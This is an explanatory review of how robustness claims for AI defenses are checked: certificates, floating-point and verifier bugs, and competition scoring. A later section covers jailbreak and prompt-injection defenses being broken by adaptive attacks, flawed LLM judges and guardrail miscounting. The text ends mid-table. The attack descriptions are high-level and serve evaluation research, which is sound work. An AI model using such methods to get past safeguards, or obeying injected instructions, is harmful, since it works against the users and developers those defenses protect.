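The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. A change of size r then lowers the probability of "cat" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A change of 0.1 would lower it from 0.89 to about 0.80, and a change of 0.31 would lower it to 0.5, where the prediction could change to another label.

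Extra copies raise the radius slowly. Even if every copy gets the same label, R is 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000.

The certificate also has a 0.1% chance of error, which comes from the confidence level. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls such certificates approximate for this reason. A developer who certifies 10,000 images at this level should expect up to ten of them to use a value of p that is too high. Some of those radii will still be correct, since few real boundaries match the worst case.

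### Computers round their numbers

Most certification proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round after almost every operation. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the boundary between two labels lay between these results, two correct programs that add in different orders could run the same network and output different labels.

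Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors against the exact solver by Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened each image until the solver could only just prove it robust. They then used the solver to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random adjustments of less than a millionth to the pixel values. They tested 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running each network in five ways in a common software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the solver had ruled out. One fast calculation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

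A looser proof leaves more room for rounding error. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an older and less exact method related to α,β-CROWN, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions, so it produced no false certificates there.

Jin and colleagues broke certificates without darkening the images. They moved each image towards the nearest decision boundary, almost as far as its certified radius allowed, and then tried neighbouring floating-point values. The attack succeeded on up to 23% of images for a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% for a neural network. For these rates, a change counted as permitted if its norm, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, was within the radius. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on the norm to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

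Many of these violations matter little in practice. An attacker gains almost nothing if a certificate is wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place. The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate, because rounding errors alone could change the label. They showed that an attacker could then rescale the network's scores so that they look normal.

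Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network and the data. Jin and colleagues report that attacks remained possible even with a margin of 0.1. They recommend applying interval bounds to the rounding, so that each operation produces a lower and an upper limit and the certifier reports the lowest possible radius. Jia and Rinard add that a sound verifier should specify which software may run the network, since a faster calculation method can invalidate the guarantee.

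### Bugs in certifiers and verifiers

Some certifiers rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the image changes. If the top score leads by 3 and L is 2, no change smaller than 3/2 = 1.5 can close the gap, so the certified radius is 1.5. A program that wrongly computed L = 1 would report a radius of 3. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that the power method, a common way to estimate L, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

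Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also found programming errors in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. They trained an MNIST network with no defense, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel and leave the network's behavior the same, but the certifier computed constants that were far too small. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean budget of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of them.

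An ordinary attack exposed this error. The network's accuracy without an attack was 98.45%, and the attack caused it to misclassify 8,682 images it had previously classified correctly. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 11.63%, far below the certified 98.42%. Anyone checking a certificate can run the same comparison, but it won't expose an error if the attack misses the counterexamples.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a test for those harder cases. It uses adversarial examples designed to evade even strong attacks, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had planted ones that a good attack should find. Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the budget while resisting PGD elsewhere. They kept only the points that escaped both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. This left 206 counterexamples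 in 26 networks, and any proof of robustness for the corresponding inputs must be false.

Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs. Two of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same networks because they shared a software library. Some networks average the values in small windows of the image, and the library assumed that these windows never overlap or leave gaps. When the assumption was wrong, the library gave incorrect bounds without a warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the bug, since both gave the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed it. The third verifier that failed was the 2023 version of Marabou, whose developers suspected a problem with an external solver.

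### What the verifier competition can detect

VNN-COMP awards a tool ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but for most problems nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check whether it is valid. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the reported proof counts as correct.

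The organisers tightened this procedure in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both be right. Now a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns its tool the points.

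In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one wrong answer, on a problem from SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, eight of them on SoundnessBench. The penalties for wrong answers cover both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, so there may have been fewer false proofs than wrong answers. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems and received no penalties.

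A competition score without penalties is weaker evidence than a checked proof. SobolBox, another entrant, earned points for 204 reported proofs, although its developer describes such results as unsound because they rest on sampling. The competition can miss larger errors too. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, a type of image network, but the results later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer set, while the next best tool managed 123. The competition offers little evidence on whether ACT's results are right, because the set leaves out most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

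Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, so any reported proof pointed to a bug. Developers who know this can hide such a bug by not reporting proofs, so Zhou and colleagues mix in ordinary problems.

### A certifier with a proof of its own

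Tobler and colleagues responded to the bugs they found by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They wrote a formal definition of robustness, and Dafny checked that the code certifies an output only when the definition holds. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and uses a slower method that never underestimates the Lipschitz constants. It computes the constants once for each network, and then only has to compare gaps between scores with L times the budget to certify an image.

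Formal verification rules out the three faults that Tobler and colleagues had found in the earlier certifier, but they cite an estimate that verifying a program this way takes about ten times as much work as writing it. Their certifier handles only fully connected networks with one simple type of neuron, and only Euclidean budgets. They acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The formal definition describes a network that calculates exactly, but ordinary software for running networks does not.

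### How large are certified budgets and networks?

One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from six networks trained to be easy to certify. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All limits on perturbation size are in the max norm.

| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
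|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard network but may be more robust. If all the undecided images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. Across all six networks, the verifier spent more than 800 hours of computing time on undecided cases.

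At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the standard network's robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The figure is low because the network is not very robust, and a better proof could raise the lower bound by at most 1.34 percentage points. The adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues attacked kept 47% accuracy under attack at almost the same budget, but without a proof. A developer can therefore choose a lower figure that is nearly settled or a higher one that a later attack may reduce.

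Verifiers can handle some much larger networks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. But some of them allowed changes to only one pixel, and 18 problems are too few to estimate certified accuracy. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters and were tested with a budget of 1/255. Randomized smoothing can be applied to networks of any size because it needs only the labels they output, but each certified answer takes thousands of runs of the network.

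A certificate may also cover smaller changes than a realistic attacker can make. The average certified radius that Jung and Szyller measured for ordinary images under randomized smoothing is about a quarter of the Euclidean change that the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 allows. Certificates for physical changes also exist, but the changes they cover are tiny. One set of competition problems covers a robot's camera moving by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turning by 0.00025 degrees.

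### The labor of checking

Checking an attack-based claim usually requires a new attack for each defense, but much of the work of checking a certificate carries over from one paper to the next. Researchers can reuse a thoroughly tested verifier on every network it supports.

The amount of computation depends on the method. Checking 10,000 images with interval bounds takes about as much as running the network twice on each image. For the same images, a PGD attack with 20 steps needs 200,000 gradient calculations, and randomized smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of each image needs 100 million runs of the network. Exact verifiers can run for many minutes on one image without reaching a result. Old verification software may not run at all. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) could get only some of the tests in a certification toolkit to work.

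A checker with limited time should first attack the images that the paper reports as certified, since one confirmed adversarial example refutes an exact certificate. The checker should then repeat some of the proofs with a verifier that shares no code with the one used in the paper.

Some newer verifiers also save each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Users then need to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that so far this works only for particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for VNN-COMP to require such proofs from every entrant.

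## Why are defenses of language models harder to verify?

Every test and certificate described so far depends on a stated limit to what the attacker may change. Claims about defenses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rarely include one. These defenses mostly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for a user, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. Papers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or injected tasks for which the attack works.

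*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had previously broken many of the image defenses. The table compares the image and language model settings.

| Element | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
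| What the attacker may change | Each pixel by a small amount, such as 8/255 | Any text of any length, and in some work the model's weights |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer or an unwanted action |
| How testers recognise success | They compare the label with the true one | They usually ask another language model |
| How testers search for attacks | They follow gradients in small steps | Text changes in whole units, so gradients help less and people often do better |
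| What they test | A fixed file of weights | Often a commercial service that its operator updates without notice |
| What the defense costs | Accuracy on one test set | Usefulness on an open-ended range of tasks |
| Proof of robustness | Available for small budgets | None for the defenses in common use |

An attack on a language model can be invalid even when there is no limit on the text it uses. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used attack programs often fail to exclude control symbols that a user could not enter in a chat. An attack that succeeds only by using such a symbol is as invalid as an image attack that changes the image more than the rules allow.

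### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had typically used a fixed list of old attack texts, or a general-purpose attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defense and used far more computing power. They attacked with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing the methods they expected to work best against each defense. They also checked every successful attack by hand.

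| Kind of defense | Name | Attack success in the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for injected instructions | MELON | 95%, or 76% if the attacker doesn't know the defense |
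| | Data Sentinel | Evaded in every case |

The fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest, and together they beat every defense they faced. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best of hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person does better than the program.

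Nasr and colleagues chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques, so their results are not an estimate of how many published defenses would fail. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so readers cannot use the table to rank them. They acknowledge that a filter may still stop careless attackers even if a determined one can get past it. But a 1% attack success rate on a list of old attacks is poor evidence of how well a defense would hold up against an attacker who knows how it works.

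### Has evaluation itself become harder?

Results on prompt injection help test this part of Rando and colleagues' argument because success is often easy to measure. In AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model handles email, files and other tools, a tester can check directly whether the model carried out the injected task, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Yet Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign all looked strong on AgentDojo until Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks, which raised the measured attack success rates by more than 90 points. Researchers had originally tested these defenses with attacks that were too weak, the same mistake they made with images.

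Strong attacks are harder to find for language models than for image models. Researchers testing an image model can start with PGD, which takes little compute and is fairly reliable, but Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable. They needed search programs, reinforcement learning and a public contest. The evidence supports Rando and colleagues on this point for both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their concern about measuring success applies mainly to jailbreaks, where somebody has to decide what counts as harmful.

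Rando and colleagues also address opposing views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than adversarial images, because a language model should never give certain answers in any context, while an image classifier must use every label correctly. They reply that even this simple goal is hard to define, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another view is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks but see little progress against the worst ones.

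The attack success rate reported in a paper is hard to verify because someone must judge thousands of answers, and few teams have the resources to read them all. Individual attacks have become easier to check, since anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing, and a reader can often judge a saved conversation without running any code.

### When the judge is wrong

Most researchers use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, 20 of 28 studies evaluated jailbreaks by attack success rate alone, so judge errors can affect their main result directly.

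For image classifiers, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. This no longer holds when a judge decides which of a language model's answers are harmful, because the judge can make the defense look weaker than it is by flagging harmless answers, or stronger by missing harmful ones. A better attack corrects neither error. Rando and colleagues give an extreme case in which a defense contains a copy of the judge and withholds every answer that the copy would flag. This defense scores perfectly no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses.

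Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared judges with human ratings. They ran five kinds of attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests, and had one judge pick out the answers that looked harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of these answers and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to this count, having swapped the two percentages.)

Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges a sample containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified about 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and about 58% of another model's. A panel of judges was not a reliable remedy, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

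These figures do not mean that a judge is wrong half the time in a whole evaluation, because the sample includes only answers that the first judge had flagged as harmful. It leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to recognise. The study also cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. It shows that a flagged answer needs checking, especially when the attack makes many attempts. One such attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues allowed for false alarms.

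Measured attack success rates also depend on the choice of judge. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, and the resulting rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks.

### How false alarms distort a low success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of judge errors. Let t be the true success rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

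measured rate = s · t + f · (1 − t)

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers from a defended model, and 20 of them are harmful, so the true success rate is 2%. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, or 67 in total. The paper would report a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the reported successes would be harmless answers.

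A perfect defense would still have a measured success rate of 5%, since the judge would flag 50 of 1,000 harmless answers. Improving the defense from a true rate of 2% to zero would lower the measured rate only from 6.7% to 5%. The judge's errors distort high success rates much less, proportionally. If 900 of the answers were harmful, the judge would flag 810 of them and 5 of the others, so the measured rate would be 81.5% instead of 90%.

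A judge's false alarms matter more when an attack is tried repeatedly. Many papers count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of several answers as harmful. If the model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate produces a measured success rate of 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Real errors tend to recur on the same requests, so the measured rate would usually rise more slowly.

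A tester who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true rate, a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, as it should. But the tester has to estimate f from answers that people have labeled. If the judge flagged 5 of 100 harmless answers, f could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The corrected rate would be 6.4% if f were 1%, and below zero if f were 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than guessing, because s − f is then close to zero.

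When the measured rate is low, reading every flagged answer is simpler. In the example, a person would read 67 answers and discard the 49 false alarms. Finding the two harmful answers that the judge missed is harder. Even if a person read 100 of the 933 unflagged answers and found nothing harmful, about 3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful. For the same reason, *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that a judge's report of 0% cannot bound the true rate unless people have labeled some answers independently.

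A real judge can make much larger errors than the one in this example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and measured its judge's errors against human labels. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. With those error rates, the formula cannot give a measured rate below 37.9%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Yet the benchmark reported that 18.65% of answers under attack were unsafe, which the correction would turn into a true rate of −42%.

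The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the full test than on the labeled answers, possibly because the labeled set contained fewer plain refusals. Error rates from one set of answers do not necessarily apply to another. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to compare models.

Comparisons between models are reliable only if the judge makes similar errors on every model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. It flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the second system looks less safe even though the two are equally safe.

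### Who did the refusing?

Researchers can judge every answer correctly and still overestimate a defense. Many developers place a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks suspicious requests, in front of a model that already refuses many harmful requests. If the combined system refuses 90 of 100 attacks, the guardrail may have stopped anywhere from none to all 90 of them.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so a tester can count the blocks by looking for that exact message. The remaining refusals come from the model. Zhang and colleagues tested one text-only guardrail on two models, with 100 requests in each test.

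| What the guardrail could read | Blocks by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also supply the original. It can easily occur in an evaluation, because the test data contain the plain request and the code may pass it to the defense. Zhang and colleagues examined several published programs and found that the way the programs store requests makes this mistake easy to make. They found no published result that the mistake had inflated, so their evidence shows that it is a risk, not that it is widespread.

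Counting the requests a guardrail blocks does not measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused them anyway. To measure that, a tester has to run the same attacks without the guardrail. On one model, attacks succeeded on 57 of 100 requests without the guardrail. When the guardrail read only what the attacker had sent, they succeeded on 48. It had blocked 28 requests, so roughly 19 of those attacks would have failed anyway. When the guardrail could read the plain requests, only one attack succeeded, and the guardrail's apparent benefit grew from 9 percentage points to 56.

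A cautious model can hide the fact that a guardrail is useless. When requests arrived as images, a system with a guardrail that reads images refused 100 of 100, and a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals, but the text-only guardrail produced none of the second's, so the model made all 91 itself. On a more compliant model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 2% with the image-reading guardrail, and 59% and 61% with two text-only ones. Researchers can expose this error without a stronger attack by counting how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model, and by running the system without the guardrail.

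### What would make the claims comparable

A paper should name the exact version of the model and its settings, because small differences can change the results. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model under several reasonable configurations, changing details such as the template that formats messages and the numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Testers can keep a copy of a model with public weights and run it again later, but they cannot do this with a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues found that results drifted by up to 10 points between collection runs, so testers should run the defended and undefended systems at the same time.

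Papers should also report the attacker's effort alongside the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack could use the best of 392 answers to each request while the other got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed about 98% of the time with 392 attempts. The researchers also sent plain harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse them, and collected 50 answers to each. Their judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. A new attack that makes many attempts therefore has to outperform simple repetition to show that its method helps.

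People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for every new attack and defense. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 answers, which is enough to expose a badly failing judge but not to correct a success rate of 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's errors reported separately for each model and each attack. The requests also need checking. In one published set of "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy.

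Each result needs a baseline without the defense and another without the attack. Maple and colleagues sent every request in plain and disguised form, and three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised versions. Those models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or given answers that the judge could not decode. A defense also needs a test on harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In one group of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the configuration with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

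Evidence about language models is harder to publish in full than evidence about images, because a working jailbreak and the answer it produces may be harmful, while an altered photograph of a panda is not. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack texts, code and judge configuration, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers cannot tune their models to the test. They keep the records for approved auditors and researchers. Other readers can check the arithmetic but cannot rerun the attacks.

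## Can the published code still be run, and what does rerunning it prove?

Developers of image defenses rarely have a safety reason to withhold their code, and many publish it, but a few years later other people often cannot run it. Even when the code reproduces the reported number, that number may be wrong.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected published defenses to test whether language models could break them. They started with about 612,000 papers from ten years and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. They narrowed these by hand to 211 defenses that had public code and differed from one another in ways that matter to an attacker. Most of the code still didn't work after a few hours of effort, which left 46 papers, or 22% of the 211.

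Only the last step tests whether code runs. The count fell from 1,652 to 211 papers because some papers did not describe a defense, some had no public code, and dozens described variants of adversarial training, of which the benchmark needed only a few.

Carlini and colleagues could not recreate the software environment, the specific library versions that the code relies on, for many of the 165 papers they excluded. Older programs may crash because a library's developers have renamed or removed a function they call. Some papers also lacked instructions for installing the libraries or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not accusing the excluded papers of errors. Those papers are untested, and their defenses could be better or worse than the 46 that ran.

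### Ten years of machine learning security papers

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 papers that use machine learning, published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Their topics range well beyond adversarial robustness, from malware detection to password guessing. Only 298 (40%) came with code. The team spent up to an hour setting up and debugging each program, and up to ten hours training a model if the authors had not supplied one. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

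The table adds up their counts for the four conferences.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Code did not run | 166 | 56% |
| Code ran and gave the published results | 59 | 20% |
| Code ran and gave different results | 11 | 4% |
| Code ran, but inputs or outputs were missing | 66 | 22% |

Only 8% of all 744 papers had code that reproduced the published results. Allowing more than an hour to repair each program would probably raise that figure. The most common obstacle was outdated or unspecified packages. Other repositories lacked files, data or instructions. One program meant to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". Just 17% of the repositories included a trained model, which matters for robustness claims because retraining produces a different model from the one in the paper.

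Later papers give the share of code that ran as either 44% (Keita and Homan, 2026, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*) or 46% (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*). Both figures can come from the original counts, because the four outcomes add up to 302 papers instead of 298. Subtracting the 166 failures from 298 leaves 132 papers, or 44%. Adding the other three outcomes gives 136, or 46% of 298.

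### Did artifact evaluation help?

The same study has led to a more important disagreement, about the effect of artifact evaluation. In this process, a committee checks whether a paper's code and data are available, whether the code runs and, for some badges, whether it gives the reported results. Keita and Homan write that introducing these committees did not significantly improve the availability or functionality of code, but Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite the study as evidence that artifact evaluation improves reproduction.

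Olszewski and colleagues ran a statistical test only on code availability, comparing papers from before 2020 with later ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.068, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). They also noticed that code which had passed through the committee at one conference, USENIX Security, ran more often than code which had not, but they had too few papers to test that difference.

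Neither observation isolates the effect of a committee. Of the four conferences, only USENIX Security had a committee from 2020 to 2022, so many of the "after" papers came from conferences without one. Participation was also voluntary, and authors with tidy code had more reason to take part.

A follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), has a better comparison, covering 2,009 papers from two conferences that introduced committees in 2017 and two that had none. Of these papers, 10% had code that ran and 3.9% had code that reproduced their results. At ACSAC, where about 90% of the available code eventually went through the committee, evaluated code was significantly more likely to run. Results at WiSec, the other conference with a committee, were similar to those at the two without one. A committee may therefore help when most authors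 take part, but having one doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Coding agents can now do some of the setup work. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event where participants used them to try to reproduce 2,226 papers from the 2026 conference. An automated judge counted 266 of the papers (12%) as fully reproduced.

### An attempt to rerun a certification toolkit

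In 2024, Moulton and colleagues tried to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for comparing robustness certificates, and documented each obstacle they met. The toolkit depends on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, which needs an old version of Python. They installed that version alongside the current one, but the toolkit could not use their modern graphics card. On an older computer with the card that the original researchers had used, the program ran out of memory. After they set aside 64 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, the program got further, then tried to use 18.5 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card that had 8. They eventually ran 16 of the original tests.

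Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures for an MNIST network with the published ones. Three differed by less than a percentage point, but one fell from 83.27% to 78% and another from 35.87% to 28%. They describe some of the differences as profound and suggest that these indicate weaknesses under stronger attacks.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for the 7.87-point gap. All five rerun figures are whole percentages, as they would be if the test used 100 images. With a sample of that size and a true accuracy of 35.87%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. The figures measure accuracy on unaltered images, so they cannot show whether the certificates still hold or how the network responds to an attack.

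### Working from the paper alone

In a 2019 study, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code, so his work tests replication rather than whether old software still runs. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position* that he succeeded with 63.5% of the papers, where success meant confirming at least three quarters of a paper's claims. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%. Clear writing and informative pseudocode predicted success best.

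*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reports that Raff also found no significant relation between the release of code and his success in reproducing papers. Because he deliberately ignored any released code, this suggests that authors who released code did not describe their methods noticeably better than authors who released none, not that code is useless. A defense can also depend on a step that the paper never mentions, such as the rounding in Sabre, which a reimplementation from the text would leave out.

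### Code release in 2025

Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to look for code in about 55,000 papers from five large machine learning and computer vision conferences. They report that the share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025, but their detailed counts are more mixed. The table compares 2025 with each conference's previous edition, which was in 2023 for ICCV and in 2024 for the others.

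| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Any code, previous edition | Any code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43.3% | 38.7% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| ICCV | 46.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 49.3% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| ICML | 40.5% | 39.4% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| NeurIPS | 47.2% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The release of training code fell everywhere, but the share of papers with either training or test code did not change at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. Some of the decline may be temporary, because there has been less time to publish the code promised in recent papers. Failed downloads may also have contributed. At NeurIPS, the researchers could not download 41% of the repositories they had identified for 2025, compared with 25% a year earlier.

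Anyone who wants to attack a published defense needs the trained weights more than the training code. In 2025, between 16% and 26% of papers at each conference provided weights. (These shares include theoretical papers, which may have no model to release.)

### A bug gives the same wrong answer twice

Suppose a bug in the evaluation code hides the gradient from the attack, and the model appears to withstand the attack on 600 of 1,000 images. A second team runs the same code with the same random seed and also gets 600. When it repeats the run with new seeds, it gets between 595 and 606. This shows that chance has little effect on the result, but the bug affects every run in the same way. Without the bug, the model might not withstand the attack on any of the images.

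Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original code carry over to the reproduction. Their study compared the programs' outputs with published figures without judging whether the programs were correct. Heye and colleagues warn that rerunning code often misses deeper flaws in method, such as testing only under artificial laboratory conditions. Hicsonmez and colleagues list other flaws that readers can't detect from the paper, including training on the test data and reporting only the best of several training runs.

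A matching result at least rules out a typing error or a missing file. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it may come from a newer library, different hardware or an error in the original work.

Released code is more useful to a critic who changes it than to one who only reruns it. Carlini could find the faulty wrapper in Sabre only because the evaluation code was public.

### What the badges certify

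Many conferences award badges defined by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society and research publisher. The definitions in the table come from ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* and from the guidelines of OOPSLA (2024), a programming conference, and sysartifacts, a site that organises artifact evaluation for systems conferences.

| Badge | What it certifies | What it leaves open about a robustness claim |
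|---|---|---|
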